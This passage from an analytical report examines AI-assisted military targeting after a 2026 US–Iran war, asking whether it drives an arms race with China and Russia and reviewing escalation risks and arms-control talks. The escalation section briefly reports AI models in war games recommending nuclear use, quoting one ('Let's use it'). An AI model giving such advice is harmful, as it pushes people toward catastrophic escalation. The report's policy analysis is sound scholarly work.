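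The American response to satellite tracking followed the same pattern. Commanders reportedly dispersed personnel early in the war because several bases had become too dangerous for normal operations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In April, Planet Labs said Washington had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. Iran still published satellite images of its own. The effort continued in late November, when Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that Washington had asked companies to limit distribution for fear that Iran could use the images to target American troops. Such limits also make it harder for independent analysts to check what American strikes hit.

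Chinese proposals to attack the network, unlike those to jam it or hide from it, require China to have its own AI targeting. To destroy backup headquarters, fuel depots and data centres, a force has to find them, rank them and check the damage, the same steps that make up the kill chain it is trying to break. If the PLA follows Zhao and Liu's advice, its demand for targeting software will rise.

Countermeasures are therefore more likely to add a second race than to slow the existing one, though the second may be cheaper, at least for the side that is hiding. The Iran war is a poor test of how well hiding works, because American aircraft were soon able to fly over Iran and look again. No government is publicly known to have cut or delayed an AI targeting programme because decoys and dispersal had made it ineffective, as one would expect if they were slowing the race.

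## How proof in combat changes an arms race

Many commentators call the growth of military AI in the United States, China and Russia an arms race. The term implies that each country builds because the others do. New programmes and countermeasures can appear in all three countries even if that isn't true, so testing the claim requires a definition of "arms race" precise enough for evidence to show that one isn't happening.

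### Arms races and the security dilemma

In 1958 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A stricter definition, which is easier to test, is a competition in which each side builds up mainly in response to the other, and faster than it otherwise would. By this definition, two rivals are racing if each doubles its drone order after learning of the other's, but not if both buy drones because drones have become cheap.

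Fear can start an arms race between states that would both prefer to avoid one. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) described how groups with no higher authority to protect them worry about attack, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts what Herz called a "vicious circle".

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the dilemma in terms of states, writing that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". For example, Britain once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended.

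The security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard with AI targeting, because the software that finds a missile launcher so that an air base can defend itself would also find it for a surprise attack. Even if an American commander wanted the software only for defence, a Chinese commander could not confirm that by looking at it.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a rival's head start can wait to see what the rival does, but one that expects a head start to be fatal has to build at the first ambiguous sign. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis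 points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### The argument in five claims

The view that combat has set off an arms race in AI targeting combines five claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Combat shows that AI targeting works.
2. Rivals see the evidence.
3. They judge themselves less safe because of it.
4. They build faster than they had planned.
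5. The first side responds by building faster too.

AI targeting software very likely made staff work faster in the Iran campaign, but the campaign offers little evidence that AI made the strikes more accurate or helped to win the war. Seven months after the first strikes, Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* described a stalemate over the Strait of Hormuz, with Iran still launching drones and missiles at American and allied bases.

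**Rivals see the evidence.** This claim is the best supported of the five. PLA Daily was discussing AI in the Iran war by April, and Russian troops have faced AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine for years. However, rivals mostly see speed and strike counts, because the United States has not published error rates.

**Rivals judge themselves less safe.** The best evidence is *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief on Chinese views of military AI. Chinese analysts worry that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, which would threaten China's ability to retaliate after a first strike. They also expect AI to improve American missile defences.

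Yuan cites a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao for this argument, and Chinese authors were discussing the effect of AI on nuclear weapons by 2019. The fear therefore predates the Iran war. The war may have made it worse, but nobody has published measurements of Chinese threat perception from before and after February 2026.

Opportunity is a motive as well as fear. Chinese writers describe AI as a chance to "overtake on the curve", meaning that a change in technology lets China catch up with a military it could not match in older weapons. An officer who sees such an opportunity would want AI targeting even if the United States had none. In Jervis's terms, this is an offensive incentive, and reassurance would do little to remove it.

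Russian officials mostly cite the threat from Ukraine as the reason for their projects. The commentator who blamed Palantir and Anthropic was speaking for himself, to a foreign audience.

The weakest claim is that proof in combat makes China and Russia build faster. No public record establishes that the Iran war sped up a Chinese programme, and SVOD, Russia's battlefield information system, kept to a schedule that the ministry had set before the war.

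Ukraine and Russia come much closer to the definition. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes each side responding to the other's moves within months. After Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network early in 2026, it put more effort into mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals and so become harder to jam. Russia also began using jet-powered drones, and Ukraine answered with faster interceptors that have AI terminal guidance. Huntington would not have called this an arms race, because he reserved the term for peacetime. Both armies would build as fast as they could in any war of this size, but what each builds clearly depends on what the other has just done.

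The last claim, about the American response, is easier to judge once the other effects of proof are clear.

### How far a war should change a rival's mind

Suppose Chinese planners are judging whether AI targeting is decisive, meaning it would give one side a large advantage in a war between strong militaries. The figures in this example are invented. Before the war in Iran, they think there is a 40 percent chance that it is. If it is decisive, they think a campaign like that one would have a 90 percent chance of reaching the tempo they observed.

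Planners also need to estimate how often a force without decisive AI would reach the same tempo. The United States controlled the air and had a target list that its staff had prepared for years. Suppose AI targeting is decisive in 40 of 100 possible worlds, and the high tempo appears in 36 of those 40. If air superiority and the old list would produce that tempo half the time anyway, it also appears in 30 of the 60 worlds where AI is not decisive. AI is therefore decisive in 36 of the 66 worlds with a high tempo, so seeing that tempo raises the probability that AI is decisive only from 40 to about 55 percent.

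If the same tempo would appear only one time in ten without decisive AI, it appears in six of those 60 worlds. AI is then decisive in 36 of the 42 worlds where the tempo appears, so the probability rises to about 86 percent.

| How often the tempo would appear without decisive AI | Probability before the war | Probability after seeing the tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 40% | about 55% |
| One time in ten | 40% | about 86% |

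Two planners can thus watch the same campaign and reasonably draw different conclusions, because they disagree about what the bombers would have achieved alone. Central Command already had Maven during the much slower 2025 campaign in Yemen, which is a reason to stay near the lower figure.

The planners should also update on the rest of the war. Suppose that a long stalemate would follow such a campaign 30 percent of the time if AI targeting were decisive, and 60 percent of the time if it were not. After a stalemate, the probability that AI targeting is decisive falls from 55 to about 38 percent in the first version of the example, slightly below where it started. In the second version, it falls from 86 to 75 percent.

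Evidence from combat may greatly change planners' confidence in a technology without changing their decision about whether to build it. Suppose a country would lose ten times as much by lacking a decisive technology as it would spend building it. Building is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the technology is decisive is above 10 percent. Planners who put that probability at 40 percent before the war would already have decided to build, so the war could affect only how much they spend and how soon.

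A country with an initial estimate of 5 percent would be below that threshold before the war. If it thought the tempo very unlikely without decisive AI, as in the second version, its estimate would rise to about 32 percent and it would start building. In the first version, its estimate would rise only to about 9 percent, just below the threshold.

Proof in combat should therefore matter most to governments that were still undecided about military AI. China and Russia had both committed to it years before the Iran war, which may be one reason their programmes show so little visible change.

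### What else proof does

Success in combat can also end an argument about money. Military programmes compete for funds, and officials who doubt a new one can keep asking for more tests, but that is harder to do once the system has worked in combat. Feinberg's order in March, which gave Maven its own budget line, followed this pattern. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that he wrote that the new status would provide "stable funding and resourcing". The change was probably coming anyway, as Manson thought, but such a budget line is much easier to defend while the system is in use in a war.

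Proof in combat can also help military programs win funding in a rival country. An officer in Beijing who wants money for sensor fusion can now cite Iran as evidence. Russia's Molniya drone got state money for mass production only after it had worked in combat, so Moscow has already based this kind of funding decision on combat results. Programs can win funding this way even if nobody feels less safe, because the officer may just have a better argument for something he already wanted.

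Demonstrations also show followers what to copy, so they can start with the ideas that worked and avoid the pioneer's spending on ideas that failed. An engineer could learn a lot from Stanley's public demonstration of Maven without stealing any code.

But followers can also misunderstand the system they are copying. Some Chinese researchers wrongly credited Maven with carrying out autonomous attacks. Superiors who believed them might order a riskier system than the American one, thinking they were only keeping up. Such mistakes can drive an arms race even when the other side has made no real improvement. In the hydrogen bomb debate that Jervis describes, supporters of a crash programme argued mainly from what the Soviet Union might build.

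Combat exposes a system's weaknesses. A rival may then spend on countermeasures instead of imitation, while the leading power learns what to repair. The tools that Palantir added after the Minab strike may worry Chinese planners more than the original system did.

### Why seeing is not the same as fielding

By the end of the Second World War, every navy could see that aircraft carriers worked. China commissioned its first in September 2012, 70 years after the Battle of Midway, and most navies have never had one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how an innovation spreads depends less on who knows about it than on who can adopt it.

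Horowitz divides adoption capacity into money and what he calls organisational capital. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how it recruits, trains, commands and promotes people. He expected forces to find such changes easier if they were young, spent more on experiments and did not define their main task too narrowly. A rich military with rigid habits can therefore fall behind a poorer one that is willing to reorganise.

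His theory helps explain why some kinds of military AI are spreading much faster than others. Terminal guidance requires little money or reorganisation. The Strategist reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells its cheapest guidance module for $150. A workshop can fit one to a drone, and the pilot still picks the target, so the unit can keep most of its existing tactics. The low price and ease of adoption help explain how quickly the technology spread to Russia's Molniyas.

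A system like Maven is much harder to adopt. The software needs data from many services in a form it can read, and the staff have to give up old procedures and learn when to doubt the results. The Americans had worked on Maven for almost nine years before the Iran war. Another military could probably adopt such a system faster by avoiding some of their mistakes, but it cannot copy the years of practice.

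In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, lists two decades of combat records among America's main advantages and claims that no other military can replicate them. That claim is too strong, because Russia is quickly collecting its own records in Ukraine. Matching the American records is a more serious problem for China, which has no recent combat to collect data from.

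Horowitz's theory is less helpful for software that improves quickly. A navy can spend 20 years learning to use a carrier because the ship stays much the same for decades, but an AI system may change several times before its users finish their training. This could help a newcomer, who can skip older versions, or whichever force is best at constant retraining. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said in September that new drone technology sometimes arrives before the purchase of the previous generation is complete. Ryan (2026) quotes him in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* and adds that Western armed forces at peace have often failed to modernise at anything like this speed.

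### What China did after the Gulf War

The closest precedent for a Chinese response to American combat is the PLA's reaction to the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and its allies bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and then defeated its army in about 100 hours on the ground. Iraq's force was large and had many Soviet and Chinese weapons, so Beijing could easily see that its own military might be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

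| Date | Change in the PLA | Time since the ceasefire of February 1991 | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | First Su-27 fighters arrive from Russia | over 1 year | Talks with Moscow began in 1990 |
| January 1993 | New strategy for local wars under high-tech conditions | nearly 2 years | Collapse of the Soviet Union |
| January 1999 | First doctrine for joint campaigns by several services | nearly 8 years | Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 |
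| 2004 | Strategy revised to centre on information networks | about 13 years | Wars in Kosovo and Iraq |
| February 2016 | Five joint theatre commands replace seven military regions | 25 years | Xi's campaign to control the PLA |

The 1993 strategy is the most likely to have been a direct response. Chinese officers began studying the war while it was still recent, and under the new guidelines, the PLA was to prepare for the kind of fighting they had seen. Even so, the strategy took almost two years. In *Active Defense* (2019), a history of Chinese military strategy, M. Taylor Fravel attributes the delay to divisions in the Party leadership after the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989. He argues that the PLA adopted a new strategy only once those divisions had eased in late 1992.

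The purchase that came soonest after the Gulf War is the least convincing example of a response to it, because negotiations began before the war. Before 1991, China's official defence budget had also started growing by more than 10 percent a year. Anyone who looked only at deliveries and budgets in 1992 would have credited the war with decisions Beijing had already made. It is easy to make the same mistake with systems that appeared on Chinese television in 2026.

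Later steps depended on several wars and on Chinese politics. During the crisis of March 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, which gave the PLA a more immediate reason to improve than a war in Kuwait. So much else had happened by 2016 that it is impossible to measure how much the Gulf War contributed to the new commands.

The Gulf War also made guided weapons look more widely used, and in some cases more effective, than they were. Television viewers saw guided bombs fly through doors and windows, but about 92 percent of the munitions in the air campaign were unguided. In a 1997 evaluation, the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had overstated what some of the guided weapons achieved. By then the PLA had been following its new strategy for four years. The strategy was still sensible,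 because guided weapons later dominated American air campaigns. A rival can therefore make a good decision based on exaggerated evidence, but such evidence could also lead it to spend heavily on a technology that fails.

If China took as long this time, it would adopt a new strategy in early 2028. Fravel's account suggests that a divided leadership delays this kind of reform, so the purges could push that date back.

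The change may also be smaller this time, because the PLA already had a strategy centred on AI when the Iran war began.

### The case against the arms-race label

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, rejected the term "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). By the standard definition, an arms race involves unusually fast growth in military forces or spending, and he found that AI accounted for at most about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. An army may use it for maintenance, payroll and translation as well as targeting, and a rival has no obvious number to match. In a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Heather Roff wrote that the phrase could itself make rivalry worse.

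Planned spending has since grown. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion in 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million in 2026. This is about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence request. The increase is smaller than it looks because it is only a request and much of it would pay for drones, not AI. Some of the money may also have come from other budgets, since the group's job includes consolidating existing work.

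The point about general-purpose technology is weaker. Railways carried wheat and passengers as well as soldiers, but the British officer of 1903 still treated a line near the Afghan border as a military move that required a response. A rival responds to the particular uses it sees as threats. China has no need to match the Pentagon's payroll software, but PLA writers do compare their own work with Maven.

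A better objection is that the programmes also have domestic causes. The PLA has had targets for 2027 and 2035 for years. In his report to the Party congress in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, Xi told the PLA to accelerate the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Companies want contracts, officers want promotion, and commercial AI keeps improving. These pressures might have produced almost the same programmes even if the United States had never used Maven in Iran.

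One reply is that the domestic and foreign causes are hard to separate. Xi set those targets partly with the American military in mind, and an officer asking for money will cite the strongest rival he can find. Jervis noted that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. If so, the rivalry matters, but the arms-race claim becomes harder to test because any programme could count as a response.

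On the stricter definition, the term "arms race" fits Ukraine and Russia well, but the public evidence on AI targeting does not show one between the United States and China. Those two are certainly competing, and each follows the other's work, but nobody has identified a Chinese targeting programme that sped up because of an American one, followed by an American programme that sped up in return. Scharre is right about the United States and China for now, but his evidence on spending is out of date, and a change in the pace of Chinese orders would weaken his argument further.

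### What the United States did next

In the January AI strategy, issued seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran, Hegseth wrote that the United States was in an "AI arms race". He told the department that "speed wins" and launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. He also wanted the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

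The strategy's public text never names China or Russia. Hegseth refers to "our adversaries" and to staying ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", though classified annexes may be more specific. He attributes the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector. The strategy also cannot be a reply to anything rivals did after the Iran war, because *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) had already described preparations for it in December.

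Jervis's theory would predict more patience from the United States, because Hegseth claims that it is ahead, and a state with a margin of safety can usually wait to see what others do. Like the officer of 1903, Hegseth does not consider the case in which neither side speeds up. A Chinese reader of the strategy would find many reasons to expect faster American progress and no condition under which the United States would slow down.

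American officials have sometimes named China openly. In 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, and said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass. She was responding to the number of Chinese ships, missiles and troops, not to Chinese AI targeting.

Recent orders on drones are less direct. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put most drone programmes under one manager because, he said, adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year (Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026)). He did not name the adversaries, but Russia and China are the obvious candidates. Russia alone could make over five million small attack drones a year at the rate a Russian official has given. A year earlier, Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders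 Pentagon to begin drone surge* had presented similar orders as a push to outpace Russia and China, but the passages it quoted from Hegseth's memos named neither country.

The largest step came on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together and have some of the powers of a separate service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. His main example was Ukraine, which he said showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". He also cited the spread of low-cost precision weapons, which he attributed to cheap computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand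 AI and drone capabilities*.

Iran probably mattered too. Its cheap drones killed American troops, and US forces used up hundreds of expensive interceptors against its drones and missiles. Scripps News cites experts who think American companies will need at least three years to refill stocks of key weapons. The new command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. So the United States, which had the better targeting software, also learned from combat with a much weaker opponent, though the lesson was more about the price of weapons than the speed of the kill chain.

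Russia may have influenced the form of the American response. Ryan points out that Ukraine and Russia had both created drone branches before the United States announced its command. But Hegseth credited Ukraine, whose branch came first.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November that sets the next steps. The Pentagon is to discuss with Congress the powers the command needs by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Vincent's account of the memorandum does not mention China or Russia.

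Congress may not support the command that Hegseth wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar one with more limited purchasing powers, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in the annual defence bill as doubtful. The president could create the command without a new law, though probably not with all the budget powers Hegseth wants. The Army has sent mixed signals. On 1 October it ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and vehicles, but it had recently told a drone warfare unit in Europe to return to being ordinary infantry.

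These moves are evidence that the United States is accelerating, but not that it is responding to Chinese or Russian AI targeting. However, PLA writers took Maven's permanent status as a sign that the system had matured. Their superiors may read the new American command the same way, even if Hegseth was thinking of Ukraine and Iranian drones when he announced it.

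## Escalation risks and attempts to agree limits

The wars since 2022 offer only indirect evidence on whether faster targeting would make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous. American officers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation when they planned the strikes on Iran. In a crisis over Taiwan or the Baltic states, both they and the Chinese or Russian officers facing them would have to fear it.

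### How a crisis could get worse

AI could leave leaders less time to check what their staff tell them. Chinese analysts whose work Yuan summarises fear that it will shorten the time for decisions while giving wrong answers based on sparse or biased data. Suppose a staff needs two hours to work out whether missile launchers leaving their base are dispersing for war or going on exercise, and software cuts this to a minute. Once each side knows that the other has such software, neither can count on the other to wait two hours, even if both would prefer to.

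Evidence from combat supports part of this argument. According to the officials who described the Minab inquiry, hurried staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence, and it did not. But they were rushing to meet a date Washington had chosen, not to avoid a nuclear attack. The best-known example of haste under nuclear threat did not involve modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided within minutes that it was a false alarm. He was right, but he had little to go on except his doubts about the system, and an officer used to accepting the system's output might have passed the warning on.

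Faster targeting could also tempt a state to fire first, because a government that expects to lose its headquarters within an hour has a reason to give its orders before then. The fear that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers adds to this pressure. The analysts Yuan cites warn that conventional and nuclear forces may share command networks. An American commander might bomb a relay station to stop missiles threatening an aircraft carrier and accidentally cut Beijing off from some of its nuclear forces.

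The attack on Iran showed that an air campaign can kill a country's top leader in its opening strikes. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attack did not test whether a country would be tempted to fire them before losing them. The war in Ukraine provides a slightly closer test. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can therefore tolerate some losses to its nuclear forces without nuclear retaliation, but Ukraine could never have disarmed Russia completely. Chinese analysts fear that the United States might one day do that to China.

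Preparing for such an attack is also risky. Iran let its units act without waiting for orders. If a nuclear power gave its missile units the same freedom, an attack would be less likely to stop them from launching, but the risk of a mistaken launch would increase.

A targeting error might also look deliberate. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If software labels a nuclear-armed launcher as conventional and an American crew destroys it, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had begun attacking its nuclear forces. An apology might not settle the matter, because neither side can see how the other's AI reached its conclusions. Minab is evidence that serious errors happen in combat and that the side responsible may be slow to explain them, as Washington has been. The claim that a nuclear rival would mistake an error for a deliberate attack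 is supported only by argument.

War-game simulations add little evidence about the escalation risks of AI targeting. *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024), a post by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, mentions that AI models tend to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games, and quotes one as writing "We have it! Let's use it". But recommending a nuclear strike is a different task from finding launchers, and the models are more than two years old. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, accepts that AI mistakes will cost lives but says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how such mistakes could start or escalate a war.

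Better information can also help leaders avoid escalation in a crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of the photographs on 16 October and had six days to weigh an air strike against a blockade before he announced the blockade. Had he found out later, he might have had only hours. AI could similarly give leaders fuller information sooner. Software that compares ten sensors in a minute might expose a false alarm like Petrov's and give a president more time to think during a long-range missile's half-hour flight.

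This case also rests on argument and history. It depends on what a government does with the time it saves, and the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian harm teams before the Iran war are a bad sign. It also depends on how precise the information is. A satellite image of a rival's launchers still in their garages is reassuring, but it also shows an attacker where to aim.

### China's warning

On 11 March 2026, the day Admiral Cooper praised AI in his video, China's Defence Ministry condemned the American approach to military AI. Its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, was answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports Jiang's view that all relevant weapons must be under human control. He warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and against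 giving algorithms the power to determine life and death. The ministry also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance".

Morris and colleagues call this criticism hypocritical, because the PLA is building AI for war and will almost certainly use it. But China has never opposed all military AI. According to Fudan University, a Chinese envoy named Shen called it an irreversible trend. Most publicly described Chinese systems also keep a person in charge of the final decision. The air force's software proposes strike plans, and even Norinco's highly automated system left the order to fire to a person.

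Beijing's position is difficult because Maven, at least as Cooper described it, meets the same standard. If a person's approval is enough, the United States was already following the Chinese rule in Iran, but if approval is not enough because the software shapes the decision too much, China's strike planner may have the same fault. The ministry can use the word "excessively" to apply the strict test to Washington and the lenient one to the PLA.

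Bargaining explains the warning better than hypocrisy. A country that trails in a technology gains from rules that hold back the leader, and Jiang called for governance centred on the United Nations. China has also been careful about what it would give up. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, a ban would cover almost nothing known to be in development. The distinction between advice and decision does seem to be real in Chinese military thinking, but Beijing has drawn it in a way that barely restricts the PLA.

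### Russian and American resistance

Russia accepts human control in principle but resists putting it in a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a Russian submission to the United Nations that calls human control an important constraint but opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Russia has a point, since governments have not agreed whether five seconds spent on a target would count as meaningful, but a state that wanted the rule could propose a definition.

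In December 2024 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported. Only Belarus and North Korea also voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia strike, Russian forces have since launched drones that nobody could call off.

The United States prefers non-binding guidelines. One military argument for this is that an army facing a swarm of AI-controlled drones would need AI to stop it, as David van Weel of NATO said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Trump gave another reason in September, when he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

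The United States wants freedom of action and China wants restraint, which is consistent with the American lead in AI. Russia does not fit this pattern, because it trails both countries in general AI but still opposes binding rules. The war in Ukraine is a likely reason, since jamming there makes autonomous weapons more useful, and a treaty would restrict those weapons.

### Promises between Washington and Beijing

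Presidents Biden and Xi made the firmest US-Chinese statement on military AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's summary of the meeting included the same point.

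The Lima statement was not binding, but the US and Chinese governments have since repeated the principle of human control in some form. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This is broader than the Lima wording because "informing" covers the analysis the president receives before deciding. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 called for human control of all relevant weapons. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions for such promises and were not discussing how to enforce them.

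The Lima commitment also does not address the main escalation risks. If American software found Chinese nuclear launchers and American officers bombed them with conventional weapons, the two countries would be in a nuclear crisis. Yet both governments would have kept the commitment, because people would still control every decision to use nuclear weapons.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had made a wider promise that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. In the vaguer Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi said only that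 the two countries should keep AI under human control.

Even Bessent's version would forbid very little. The whole campaign against Iran, including the strike on Minab, would have complied with it because the president ordered the war.

Two less noticed agreements from September could be more useful. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry also said that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If an American missile hit a Chinese nuclear launcher by mistake, a working line would let Washington explain the mistake within minutes, though Beijing might not believe it.

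It is unclear whether the AI channel would cover such a case. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent linked the channel to a dialogue about testing advanced models and alerting each other to serious incidents, without mentioning targeting. On 20 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details about their content.

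Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a declaration that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes.

### The summit on responsible military AI

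Since 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea have led a series of summits known as REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". The summits cover military AI in general, including decision-support systems, but their documents are not binding. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026.

| Summit | States endorsing the document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
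| The Hague, 2023 | over 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | over 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 by July | no | no |

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day. The later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes Ukraine, Japan, Germany and three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan), but not Russia or Israel.

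The 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. But RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that they left out an expert commission's call for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons use. This omission was predictable, since in 2025 every nuclear-armed state had either opposed a UN resolution on AI and nuclear risks or abstained.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The summit ended more than three weeks before the first strikes on Iran, so the war cannot be why Washington and Beijing stayed away. RSIS points instead to lost momentum after a delay, worse US-Chinese relations, and disputes between the United States and Europe.

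### The UN decision of 21 November

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In October 2026, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states backed negotiations on binding rules. The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do.

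The Red Cross wanted countries to draft a treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Negotiators reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on the last day. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

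Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The change let Washington and Moscow join the work without accepting that it would lead to a treaty. Campaigners blamed both governments for the weak wording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

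Still, the experts now have to do more than discuss, and they can build on a report that an earlier group finished in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes that report as significantly watered down. Decisions at the end of the two years will again require consensus, so either China or Russia could still refuse a binding text.

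Most of the AI targeting in the Iran war would fall outside any such text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Russia's V2U drones would probably qualify, as would the Harpy. Maven, SVOD and the Chinese air force's strike planner would not, because a person approves their suggestions. Drones with only terminal guidance and software that analyses warnings of a nuclear attack would also fall outside the definition.

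A treaty on these lines could encourage token human approval. An army that wanted to keep a fast automated system could have an officer approve every target within seconds and describe the system as decision support.

### Verification and the price of restraint

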